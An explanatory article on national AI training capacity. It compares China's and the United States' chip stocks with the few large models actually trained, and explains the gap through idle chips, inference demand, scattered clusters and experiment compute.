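# Why nations train far fewer AI models than their computing power would allow

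## How a nation's theoretical training capacity is calculated

A nation's theoretical training capacity is the number of AI models of a given size that it could train in a year if all its AI chips did nothing else. Analysts calculate it from estimates of how many chips the country has and how fast they run. It comes up mainly in the debate over export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and both supporters and critics of that policy need some idea of what a country can build with a given stock of chips.

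At the end of 2025, China had access to enough chips to train, in theory, roughly 1,500 models the size of GPT-4 a year. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. The chips in the United States could have trained about 7,500 such models a year. Actual output is a small fraction of these totals. In mid-2025, Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, searched for large models and identified only 33 publicly disclosed ones worldwide, across all years, that were trained with at least half as much computing as GPT-4.

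### What goes into a training run

A large language model is a set of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model processes an enormous amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its parameters are adjusted step by step to improve its prediction of the next token. In post-training, developers adjust the model further with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted toward better answers using a score. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens and then went through both kinds of post-training, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025).

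The final training run is the run, or chain of runs, that produces the released version of a model, including post-training. "Compute" means computing power or the amount of it that a task uses. R&D compute is all the compute a developer uses to make models, which covers experiments, data generation, failed runs and the final run. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference, and it uses the same kinds of chips.

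The common unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication or addition. A training run has a size, in total FLOP. A chip has a speed, in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Theoretical capacity is what comes out when the yearly output of all the chips meets the size of one run:

**runs per year = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds in a year ÷ FLOP per run**

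The last term is the easiest to estimate when a developer publishes the details. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes two of these to the multiplication and addition that each parameter takes part in when the model makes its prediction, and about four to working backward from the error to correct the parameters. Attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others, requires additional computation, but the amount can be small. It was about 2 percent of the total in the pretraining that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes.

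DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion of them for any one token, so its training compute is 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI never published the equivalent numbers for GPT-4, so Epoch AI estimated its training compute from the hardware and the length of the run. It got 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it labels "low-precision".

Chips are usually measured against Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts every other chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. On the 16-bit numbers that developers have traditionally used for training, an H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, just under a quadrillion operations a second. At that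 speed, 200,000 chips would reach about 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists the same figure for xAI's Colossus cluster, which has 200,000 H100s and H200s.

No chip sustains its peak speed during training, because chips have to wait for data from memory and for other chips to finish their share of the work. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of peak speed used for the model's own arithmetic while a job runs. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, computes it as the observed model FLOP/s divided by the combined peak of all the chips in the job.

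Meta reported an MFU of 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 on clusters of H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). Averages over a whole project are slightly lower. The largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million chip-hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), and Epoch AI puts its training at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which together imply about 35 percent. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3, using its reported 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800, gives 33 percent. So 35 percent is a reasonable central value, though some developers may achieve less. The Beam report measured 21 percent on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and 18 percent when the average included the slow warm-up after restarts.

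### Counting China's chips

The number of chips is the hardest part to determine because nobody publishes it. The most detailed public estimate for China is Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk. It adds up four sources of supply, for a total of about 2.8 million H100e.

| Source of chips | Median estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
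| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The evidence is strongest for legal imports because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Chinese buyers acquired nearly two million chips this way, but about 1.5 million were H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to satisfy the export rules. An H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100, so the H20s together add only 224,000 H100e.

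For smuggling, Zakaria took a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 from the think tank CNAS and ran his own simulation for 2025, drawing each uncertain input at random 200,000 times. His result of 312,000 H100e is sensitive to new evidence. It was 240,000 until news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median for all smuggling through 2025, 660,000 H100e, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Each median falls well inside the other estimate's range.

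Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from domestic makers. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and smaller firms supply the rest. These figures are based on the chips' specifications on paper, and ChinaTalk doubts that the chips meet them in practice.

Remote access is the largest and least certain item. It covers chips outside China that Chinese companies rent, or that are in data centers they have built abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. Cloud companies do not disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow the amount to between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, with the low end more likely if press reports are accurate. Latency looks like a weak reason to avoid using these chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk says it probably stops Chinese developers from doing so. Distance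 delays replies to users, but a training job can run for weeks inside one data center wherever its owner is. A reader commenting on the article made the same objection and suggested that China's rules on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle.

The overall range, 1.8 to 4.8 million, is probably too wide for a 90 percent range, unless the remote figure is off by far more than ChinaTalk allows. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends, and the total would reach either one only if all four estimates were off in the same direction.

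One outside check is Nick Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* in ChinaTalk, which estimates how many chips China's AI workloads need and also arrives at 2.8 million H100e. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the workloads need only about 558,000 H100e, and the final figure assumes that 20 percent of all the chips China has acquired are working at any given moment (whole-fleet utilization). At 10 percent the result would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent 1.9 million. A second check, suggested by a reader, is a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP). If that is a 16-bit figure, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, slightly below the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China's borders.

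### The sum for China

China's chips are equivalent to 2.8 million H100s (H100e), each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 35 percent utilization, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, or 31.5 million seconds. Training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so China could complete roughly 1,500 such runs a year, one for about every 1,900 H100e.

Uncertainty in the chip count alone means the estimate could range from about 940 runs a year to 2,500. Leaving out remote access also lowers it to about 940, and using the Beam report's 21 percent utilization would lower it to 870. Training only a handful of such models a year is about as puzzling for a country that could train 900 as for one that could train 1,500.

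Capacity can also be calculated from chip-hours, without using peak speed or utilization. In a year, 2.8 million chips supply 24.5 billion chip-hours. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a chip with about the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but slower connections to other chips. A year's supply is therefore enough to train about 8,800 such models. This is more than the figure for GPT-4 because DeepSeek-V3 needed only about a sixth of the arithmetic. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's reported hours, and Corvino multiplies them by 1.5 on the grounds that Chinese laboratories have reason to understate their computing, which would still leave enough for about 5,900 models.

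The result depends more on the choice of model than on anything else in the formula. GPT-4 is a convenient unit but an old one, because the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Epoch lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. China's entire stock of computing power could train about 60 models of that size a year.

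### The United States, and what a national share measures

The best recent figure for the United States comes from customs records. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. These data show where the chips are, but not who owns or uses them. The world's leading chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, and 72 percent of that is 14.4 million, enough for about 7,500 training runs the size of GPT-4's.

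| Size of run | Training compute (FLOP) | Runs per year, China (2.8 million H100e) | Runs per year, United States (14.4 million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 9,300 | 48,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,460 | 7,500 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 800 | 4,100 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 61 | 310 |

All the entries assume 35 percent utilization, which is why DeepSeek-V3 comes out at 9,300 here and at 8,800 by chip-hours.

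The two countries' columns are not strictly comparable, because ChinaTalk's total includes a million H100e outside China, some of which may be in American data centers and so appear in both columns. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This is close to the 72 percent located in the United States, but the match is something of a coincidence, since these companies also build data centers abroad and other firms own chips in America.

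China's share of the world's AI computing power is about 5, 10 or 14 percent, depending on what is counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's count of legally imported chips and Huawei chips gives about the same share, 1.2 million H100 equivalents out of 20 million. Adding smuggled chips and those from smaller domestic makers raises the count to 1.8 million, or 9 percent, which is close to the customs-based estimate of computing power located in China. Adding chips accessed remotely raises the share to 14 percent. An older, often quoted split of 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China comes from Pilz and colleagues. They also measured location, but their dataset of known supercomputers covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity as of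 March 2025.

These totals are for the end of 2025 and will go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped chips with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk's count of all the capacity inside China at the end of 2025.

### What the formula takes for granted

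Some of the chips in these totals were not yet running. Epoch AI counts chips when their makers deliver them, but according to its *AI Chip Owners* documentation, installing them can take weeks or months more. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* allows for a lag of one quarter and estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025. With the same 72 percent share, that would lower the American figure from 7,500 runs to about 6,000. Neither Epoch AI nor ChinaTalk subtracts chips that have burned out or gone out of service, but the error is probably small because stocks are growing so fast.

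The formula also treats every H100e as the same, whichever chip it came from. Peak speed depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. The peak speed and the utilization in the formula therefore have to refer to the same number format. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, and using that figure while leaving utilization at 35 percent would wrongly double every country's calculated capacity. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training with 8-bit arithmetic, and the model's 33 percent utilization falls to about 17 percent when measured against the 8-bit peak.

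Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster than using 8-bit numbers, so measuring capacity in 8-bit operations leaves out the extra speed. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, judged that most training did not yet use 4-bit arithmetic, while ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* holds that newer models do. Insofar as ChinaTalk is right, the calculations above understate American capacity more than Chinese capacity, because most Blackwells are outside China.

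The formula leaves out memory and networking. Inference is often limited by how quickly a chip can fetch numbers from memory, so the H20 may serve users better than an H100 despite its much lower H100e rating. H100e is a better measure for training, which depends more on raw arithmetic. But a large training run also needs thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and a country's H100e total can be very misleading because it ignores how well the chips are connected. ChinaTalk compares two imaginary countries that each own 2 million H100e. One has 1.55 million chips, with the best of them tightly connected in a few data centers. The other has 7 million, mostly weak and scattered. ChinaTalk argues that only the first could train the next generation of frontier models, because weaker chips must communicate more often over links far slower than their own memory.

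The argument does not fully support this thought experiment's conclusion for intermediate cases. IFP calculates that Chinese laboratories could match American training clusters with H200s, a generation behind Blackwell, for about 50 percent more money. But the H200 is a strong chip with good networking, and most of the imaginary country's 7 million chips are neither strong nor well networked. Using chips of that kind carries a penalty even at modest scale. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, placing a job on randomly chosen machines in a cluster of just 512 chips can make it two or three times slower.

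The formula assumes that chips can be combined wherever they are. Training a GPT-4-scale model would take 1,900 H100e a year, and finishing in a month would take about 23,000 working in sync, normally on one site. Smuggled chips may be hard to assemble on that scale, since Nvidia will not service them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data center. The assumption is more realistic for American chips, which are more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a single laboratory with a million H100e could run dozens of GPT-4-scale jobs at once.

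Even with perfect chips in perfect clusters, a training run needs a finished recipe: the data, the model's design and the many settings that govern training. The formula leaves out the work of finding that recipe and assumes that each of the 1,500 runs succeeds the first time. It also assumes that there are enough engineers to conduct all the runs and enough money for the chips and power. Finally, it counts every chip as available for training, although many are busy answering users' requests and others are idle.

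## Chips that serve users, do other work or stand idle

Most AI chips never train a large model. Some are waiting to be installed, some have no work, and most of the busy ones rank videos, choose advertisements or answer users' questions. In the United States, most of the capacity not used for training goes to other work. In China, a sizeable part is also wasted. It is hard to say how large that part is, because nearly every published figure for idle chips measures something slightly different.

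### Waiting for installation

National totals include chips that are still waiting to be installed. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install new ones in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. The delay between sale and use may be longer, since Nvidia may record a sale when a server maker takes the chips, before they reach a data center. If that delay is two quarters rather than one, 12 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide were running at the end of 2025, not 16 million.

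These losses are large because the stock is growing fast. It roughly tripled in 2025, so a delay of a few months leaves out a fifth of it or more. If growth slowed to 50 percent a year, a three-month delay would leave out only about 10 percent.

Slow data center construction probably doesn't delay the use of chips in China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centers for the research firm SemiAnalysis and found that developers routinely deliver a 100-megawatt site in under a year.

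### Idle chips in China

China's local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data centers in 2023 and 2024, and EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* cited reports that up to 80 percent of the new capacity was unused. A JPMorgan report that caused a stir in China in 2026 gave the same percentage. Guancha, a Chinese news site, objected in *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) that this figure covered data centers of every kind, including those used for ordinary web hosting.

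Low utilization does not always mean that chips are idle. Guancha lists five things that people in the industry call utilization: how many racks hold equipment, how many installed machines stay switched on, how heavily the chips are loaded, how much of its speed a training job keeps after waiting and restarts, and how much of the capacity earns money. An empty rack has no chips in it, so it does not lower the national chip count. At one center in western China, built for about a thousand chips, fewer than half the racks were full, but the relevant figure here is that the installed servers were less than 30 percent utilized.

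The most useful national figure comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. According to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), CAICT put China's supply in 2025 at about 3.8 billion card-hours (one card running for one hour) and use at 1.4 billion, or 36.8 percent. But 434,000 cards could supply 3.8 billion card-hours in a year, and Chinese buyers took more than 2.7 million AI accelerator cards in 2024 alone, according to CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025). So the 36.8 percent either covers a minority of the country's chips or is based on a unit bigger than one ordinary card. If the chips left out are mostly in the big internet companies' own data centers, the true national figure is higher, because those companies report hardly any unused capacity.

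Another popular figure, utilization of "under 30 percent", only partly reflects idleness. Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) explains that Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, calculated it by multiplying the chips' speed (about 0.6 of their rated speed) by their load (about 0.5). The 0.6 overlaps with model FLOP utilization, which the theoretical calculation has already deducted, so subtracting the full 70 percent for idle chips would count the same loss twice. Zhang's load factor implies that about half of the capacity is idle.

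There is also plenty of evidence that chips are in short supply. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that almost no card in the company's cloud was idle. Huxiu estimates China's demand for domestic AI chips in 2026 at 4.2 million or more, while SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, can produce 2.6 million on its most advanced line. In *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, a commentary from the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, Guo (2026) reports that some high-end cards still sell for 70 percent of their original price after five years.

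Averages hide how uneven the use is.

| Type of center | Reported utilization | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Leading computing platforms | 90–95% | Huxiu |
| Leading centers in the thousand-chip class | 60–85% | Guo |
| State-owned and western centers in the thousand-chip class | 25–45% | Guo |
| Clusters in the ten-thousand-chip class | 25–40% | Guo |
| Small and medium centers in general | 20–30% | Huxiu |

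The figure for the largest clusters is odd, because Guo also writes that centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips are running at close to full load, and large clusters almost certainly consist of those chips. The two claims could both be true if customers have reserved chips without keeping them busy, which would look like a shortage to everyone else. Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, said at an industry conference in November 2026 that a customer may hold a chip that is not steadily completing any useful task, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*.

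China built data centers that it could not fill partly because local officials turned Beijing's goal of self-sufficiency in computing into targets they could report for money invested, racks installed and petaFLOPs of capacity. Companies care about the cost of an hour of useful work, and Huxiu argues that nothing connects the two sets of measures. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* likewise blames rivalry between governments and speculative building. Many projects also counted on state-owned enterprises as customers. When that demand did not come, centers in western China sat idle or ran at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top chipmaker warns that rushed AI data center capacity could remain*.

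Western China has about a third of the country's AI computing capacity but only 11 percent of the demand, by Guo's figures. The equipment there explains the lack of training better than distance, the other usual explanation. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, attributes underuse of the country's lower- and mid-tier chips to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between buyers and sellers. Distance is a real handicap for answering users, because signals from some regions take 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, but, as with chips abroad, it is a poor reason not to train a model in the west.

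A reasonable estimate is that half to two-thirds of the chips in the centers these surveys cover are idle. The share is probably lower for China's whole stock of 2.8 million H100e. More than a third of that stock is abroad, largely because Chinese companies cannot get enough good chips at home, so they are unlikely to leave many of the chips they have abroad unused.

### Recommendation systems and other work

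American chips are in greater demand, and rental prices per chip-hour rose about 30 percent in early 2026. But much of their work has little to do with building frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

In May 2026, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that the five developers with the most AI compute probably had less than half of the world's total between them at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 percent of the chips in operation, depending on how long chips take to install, and Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs together had very roughly 15 percent.

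Epoch AI published firmer figures in September. Its median estimates are 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's lab and 0.62 million for xAI, which by then belonged to SpaceX. The total of 6.1 million is 38 percent of the world's operating chips if the lag is one quarter and 51 percent if it is two, so the labs' combined share is probably, but not certainly, under half. The figure for Google DeepMind alone could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

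Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than any other company, and says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. The cloud business uses some of that compute to run Gemini models for business customers and rents the remainder to outside companies. DeepMind shares the other half with internal uses such as recommendation systems, which select what each user sees next. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, and outside analysts estimated that in mid-2025 it divided its chips about equally between frontier AI and recommendations for its feeds and advertisements. It has probably moved more of them to frontier AI since then.

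Outside the five labs, smaller developers also train language models, and other companies train models for video, biology and robotics. But much of the compute there serves existing products, and its owners would give up revenue by switching those chips to training.

For China, ChinaTalk estimates that recommendation systems at companies such as Douyin, Taobao and Pinduoduo keep 30,000 H100e busy around the clock, and that surveillance, military and industrial systems take another 45,000. ChinaTalk calls the 45,000 the least certain number in its analysis, but the 30,000 also looks doubtful. Even if Meta's fleet in mid-2025 was only half its size at the end of the year, the half devoted to recommendations would have been more than 500,000 H100e, nearly 20 times ChinaTalk's figure for all of China. Part of the gap may be real, since many Chinese recommendation systems run on specialized chips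 that the national count may not include. But a gap this large still suggests that ChinaTalk missed some demand, which would make some working chips look idle.

### Serving users

A developer's own chips also have to serve its customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. That split excludes the chips that Microsoft and other cloud companies use to run OpenAI's models for their own customers. Those chips may add about 25 percent to OpenAI's total, which would raise the share for inference from 50 to 60 percent.

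Epoch AI gives no such split for Anthropic, but the company's growth suggests that inference was competing with research for compute in 2026. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, while its spending on compute reportedly only doubled between that quarter and the next. Higher prices or more efficient models could account for part of the difference, so this is only a hint about the direction of the change.

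If all five labs divided their compute as OpenAI did, they would have had about 3 million H100e for R&D at the end of 2025, or 15 percent of all AI chips sold worldwide.

No Chinese developer in these sources has published a comparable split. The fullest substitute is ChinaTalk's estimate of demand, which adds up every kind of AI work in China and then allows for slack. The total comes to about 2.8 million H100e, close to the count of chips supplied.

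| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inference running around the clock | Sum of all uses | 237,000 H100e |
| Chips installed to provide it | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 H100e |
| Training work in a year | Sum over developers | 298 million H100e-hours |
| Usable hours per training chip | Four months × 80% | 2,336 hours |
| Chips installed for training | 298 million ÷ 2,336 | 128,000 H100e |
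| Minimum installed base | 431,000 + 128,000 | about 558,000 H100e |
| Total stock | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million H100e |

The largest item in the 237,000 is business use of models through programming interfaces, at 50,000 H100e. ChinaTalk scaled this from American usage, guessing that Chinese companies use about 40 percent as much. Serving some 300 million ordinary chatbot users, who each send a few short queries a day, takes only about 1,000 H100e.

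Inference capacity has to exceed average demand because demand falls at night, operators keep a margin for sudden peaks, and chips pause while they wait for memory. At an assumed 55 percent utilization, average demand of 237,000 H100e requires a capacity of 431,000, though ChinaTalk considers anything from 40 to 70 percent plausible. The unused capacity averages about 194,000 H100e, which over a year could in principle train some 600 models like DeepSeek-V3. But it is available a few hours at a time, so it is of little use for a training run that needs thousands of chips working in step for weeks.

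The training estimate starts from DeepSeek-V3's reported chip-hours. It covers five large companies with several big runs a year each, ten medium-sized laboratories, five state or military developers, and models for images, video and self-driving cars, plus an allowance for experiments and failures. ChinaTalk assumes that training clusters are active for four months a year at 80 percent utilization. This averages 27 percent over the year, within the 25 to 40 percent range that Guo reports for China's biggest clusters.

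The 298 million hours are only 1.2 percent of the 24.5 billion that 2.8 million chips could theoretically supply in a year. At 35 percent MFU, they would support about 18 runs the size of GPT-4's, compared with the theoretical 1,500. If ChinaTalk is even roughly right, most of the gap between capacity and output arises before anyone divides compute between experiments and final runs.

The 20 percent in the last step, however, is an assumption based on conversations and other analysts' figures, and ChinaTalk considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible. Some number in that range was bound to match the supply count, so the match is weak evidence that four-fifths of China's chips are not in use.

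ChinaTalk also applies the 20 percent to the wrong quantity. It defines the figure as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but it divides the installed base by it, even though that base already includes capacity that is idle at night and training clusters that sit unused for eight months a year. The average load is 237,000 H100e of inference and about 34,000 of training, or 271,000 in total. Dividing that by 20 percent gives 1.4 million H100e, half the supply-side count of 2.8 million. To reach 2.8 million, whole-fleet utilization has to be just under 10 percent, slightly below the range that ChinaTalk considers plausible.

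ChinaTalk attributes the missing four-fifths to chips being in transit, newly installed, between runs or in reserve. Delays alone could not account for so many. Even if China's stock tripled every year, as the world's did in 2025, the delay before a chip was first used would have to average about 18 months to explain the gap. Few companies would leave their scarcest equipment in storage that long.

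More likely, ChinaTalk has underestimated demand, overestimated idleness, or both. The Chinese government's token count also suggests this, though it is hard to interpret. China's National Data Bureau reported more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to Huxiu. ChinaTalk estimates that one H100e processes about 0.8 million tokens an hour when it serves businesses. At that rate, all 2.8 million H100e running day and night would process only 54 trillion a day. So either Chinese chips process tokens much faster than ChinaTalk assumes, perhaps because many requests go to small models, or inference occupies far more than 237,000 H100e, and probably both are true to some extent.

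### Scattered and mismatched chips

Some idle chips are of little use for training a large model because no single developer can bring enough of them together. *The State of Chinese AI* (Gwern, 2024) makes the most pessimistic version of this argument, which Gwern presented as an extreme case and did not fully endorse. Gwern wrote that China probably had hundreds of thousands of H100s, but that they were scattered in lots of a dozen or a thousand, and that such chips are of little use at the frontier until one owner can devote them to a single run of three months or more. Chinese developers have since done better than the essay predicted, with recent releases including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, but its point about small lots is sound.

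In the United States, ownership of AI compute is increasingly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five biggest owners' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. In China, according to Guo's figures, cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent have only about a quarter of the market for computing centers. The three state telecom carriers have 28 percent and independent operators 22 percent, which leaves roughly a quarter for local governments' companies. China's big developers control more capacity than they own. Everlyn and colleagues found that ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of the country's delivered data center capacity and rents nearly all of it.

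Small centers have far less computing power than frontier training requires. CAICT says that pretraining a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes a cluster of 10,000 high-end chips, and it advises centers of around 100 petaFLOP/s to stick to inference and adjusting smaller models. A center of that size has about as much computing power as 100 H100s and would need 19 years for a training run the size of GPT-4's. Even an average Chinese AI center, with the equivalent of about 4,400 H100s, would need five months if all its chips worked together.

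Fast connections can partly make up for chips being scattered across sites. China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometers apart and kept more than 95 percent of the speed of a single cluster, CAICT reports, and China Mobile reached 98 percent with a 70-billion-parameter model. These were trials by large carriers with excellent networks, so the results may not apply to a typical municipal center. Different brands of chip are harder to combine. China's national computing network already links 578 pools of computing resources, but efficiency drops sharply when a job spans chips from several makers, according to Guo, because their hardware, software and methods of dividing up work are incompatible.

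Blablová and Rahman (2025) report in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that many Chinese teams run inference on Huawei's Ascend chips and keep their limited supply of Nvidia chips for large training runs. Developers often complain that Huawei's software is unstable and poorly documented. Of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90 percent were trained on Western hardware. As of mid-2025, the Ascend chips could in theory together perform about 10²⁸ FLOP a year, enough to train GPT-4 several hundred times, but they were divided among dozens of developers and ran inefficiently in large clusters.

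Huawei's chips account for about 700,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's count, so reserving them for inference would remove a quarter of the national stock from training. But reserving them this way is a preference, and it may be weakening. According to CAICT, China Mobile has trained a 200-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens using more than 10,000 domestic chips. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, that run took about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly as much as GPT-4.

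## How developers divide research compute between experiments and final runs

Even a developer with enough chips in one place uses most of its R&D compute for experiments rather than final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that final runs took between 10 and 23 percent of R&D compute spending at three companies, one American and two Chinese. The rest is experiment compute, which ranges from test runs that last a few hours to full-size models that a company never releases.

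### What experiments are for

Before starting a large run, a developer has to decide how many layers the model will have, how fast to adjust the parameters, and how much of the training text should be code, among other things. Developers can settle few of these questions from theory. Each full-size test would use as much compute as the final run, so they train smaller models and compare them.

The smallest runs serve to fit scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, from the model's size and the amount of training data. A common form is

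**L = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ**

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. To find E and the other four constants, a developer trains many small models and fits the formula to their results. Each further variable adds to the number of combinations. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) needed more than 450 runs to fit a law with three variables, namely the number of parameters and the number of tokens in each of two successive stages of training.

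Runs like these take little compute. That whole project took around 3,000 chip-hours by its own rough estimate, or about 7 per run. Training a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is about four days on a single H100 and 1/175,000 of the compute used to train GPT-4. If developers could answer all their questions at this size, experiments would make up a tiny share of the national total.

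Experiments on larger models use most of the development compute. In an ablation, the developer changes or removes one ingredient and retrains the model to see how much that ingredient mattered. Data-mixture tests vary the proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other text. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, carried out 813 development runs for its earlier Olmo models. The institute used these runs to make training more stable, compare starting values for the parameters, and choose data mixtures and other settings. The runs averaged about 840 chip-hours each. Runs at the two largest sizes, 7 and 13 billion parameters, used 68 percent of the chip-hours. The institute meant to release models of these sizes.

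Developers also use R&D compute to produce training data. An existing model writes problems, solutions or conversations, and the developer filters them and trains the next model on what is left. Generating the data is technically inference, and it can take a lot of compute. For Olmo 3, a later family of models, the institute spent 4.9 million chip-hours generating data on AMD chips that are much slower than the H100.

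Developers also run separate experiments for post-training, comparing sets of examples and ways of scoring the model's answers. Before the final run, they check that the chosen recipe still works on a larger model, in what are often called "derisking runs".

### Carrying a small result up to full size

A developer usually trains models at several sizes, each a few times larger than the last, fits a curve to their losses, and extends the curve to the size of the final run. A proposed change is worth keeping if it lowers the loss at every size and the advantage doesn't shrink as the models grow. If a test run at an intermediate size lands close to the curve, the developer can commit its chips to the final run with more confidence. Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, led by Ted Moskovitz, does this work, which Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes as reducing uncertainty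 before the company spends the compute.

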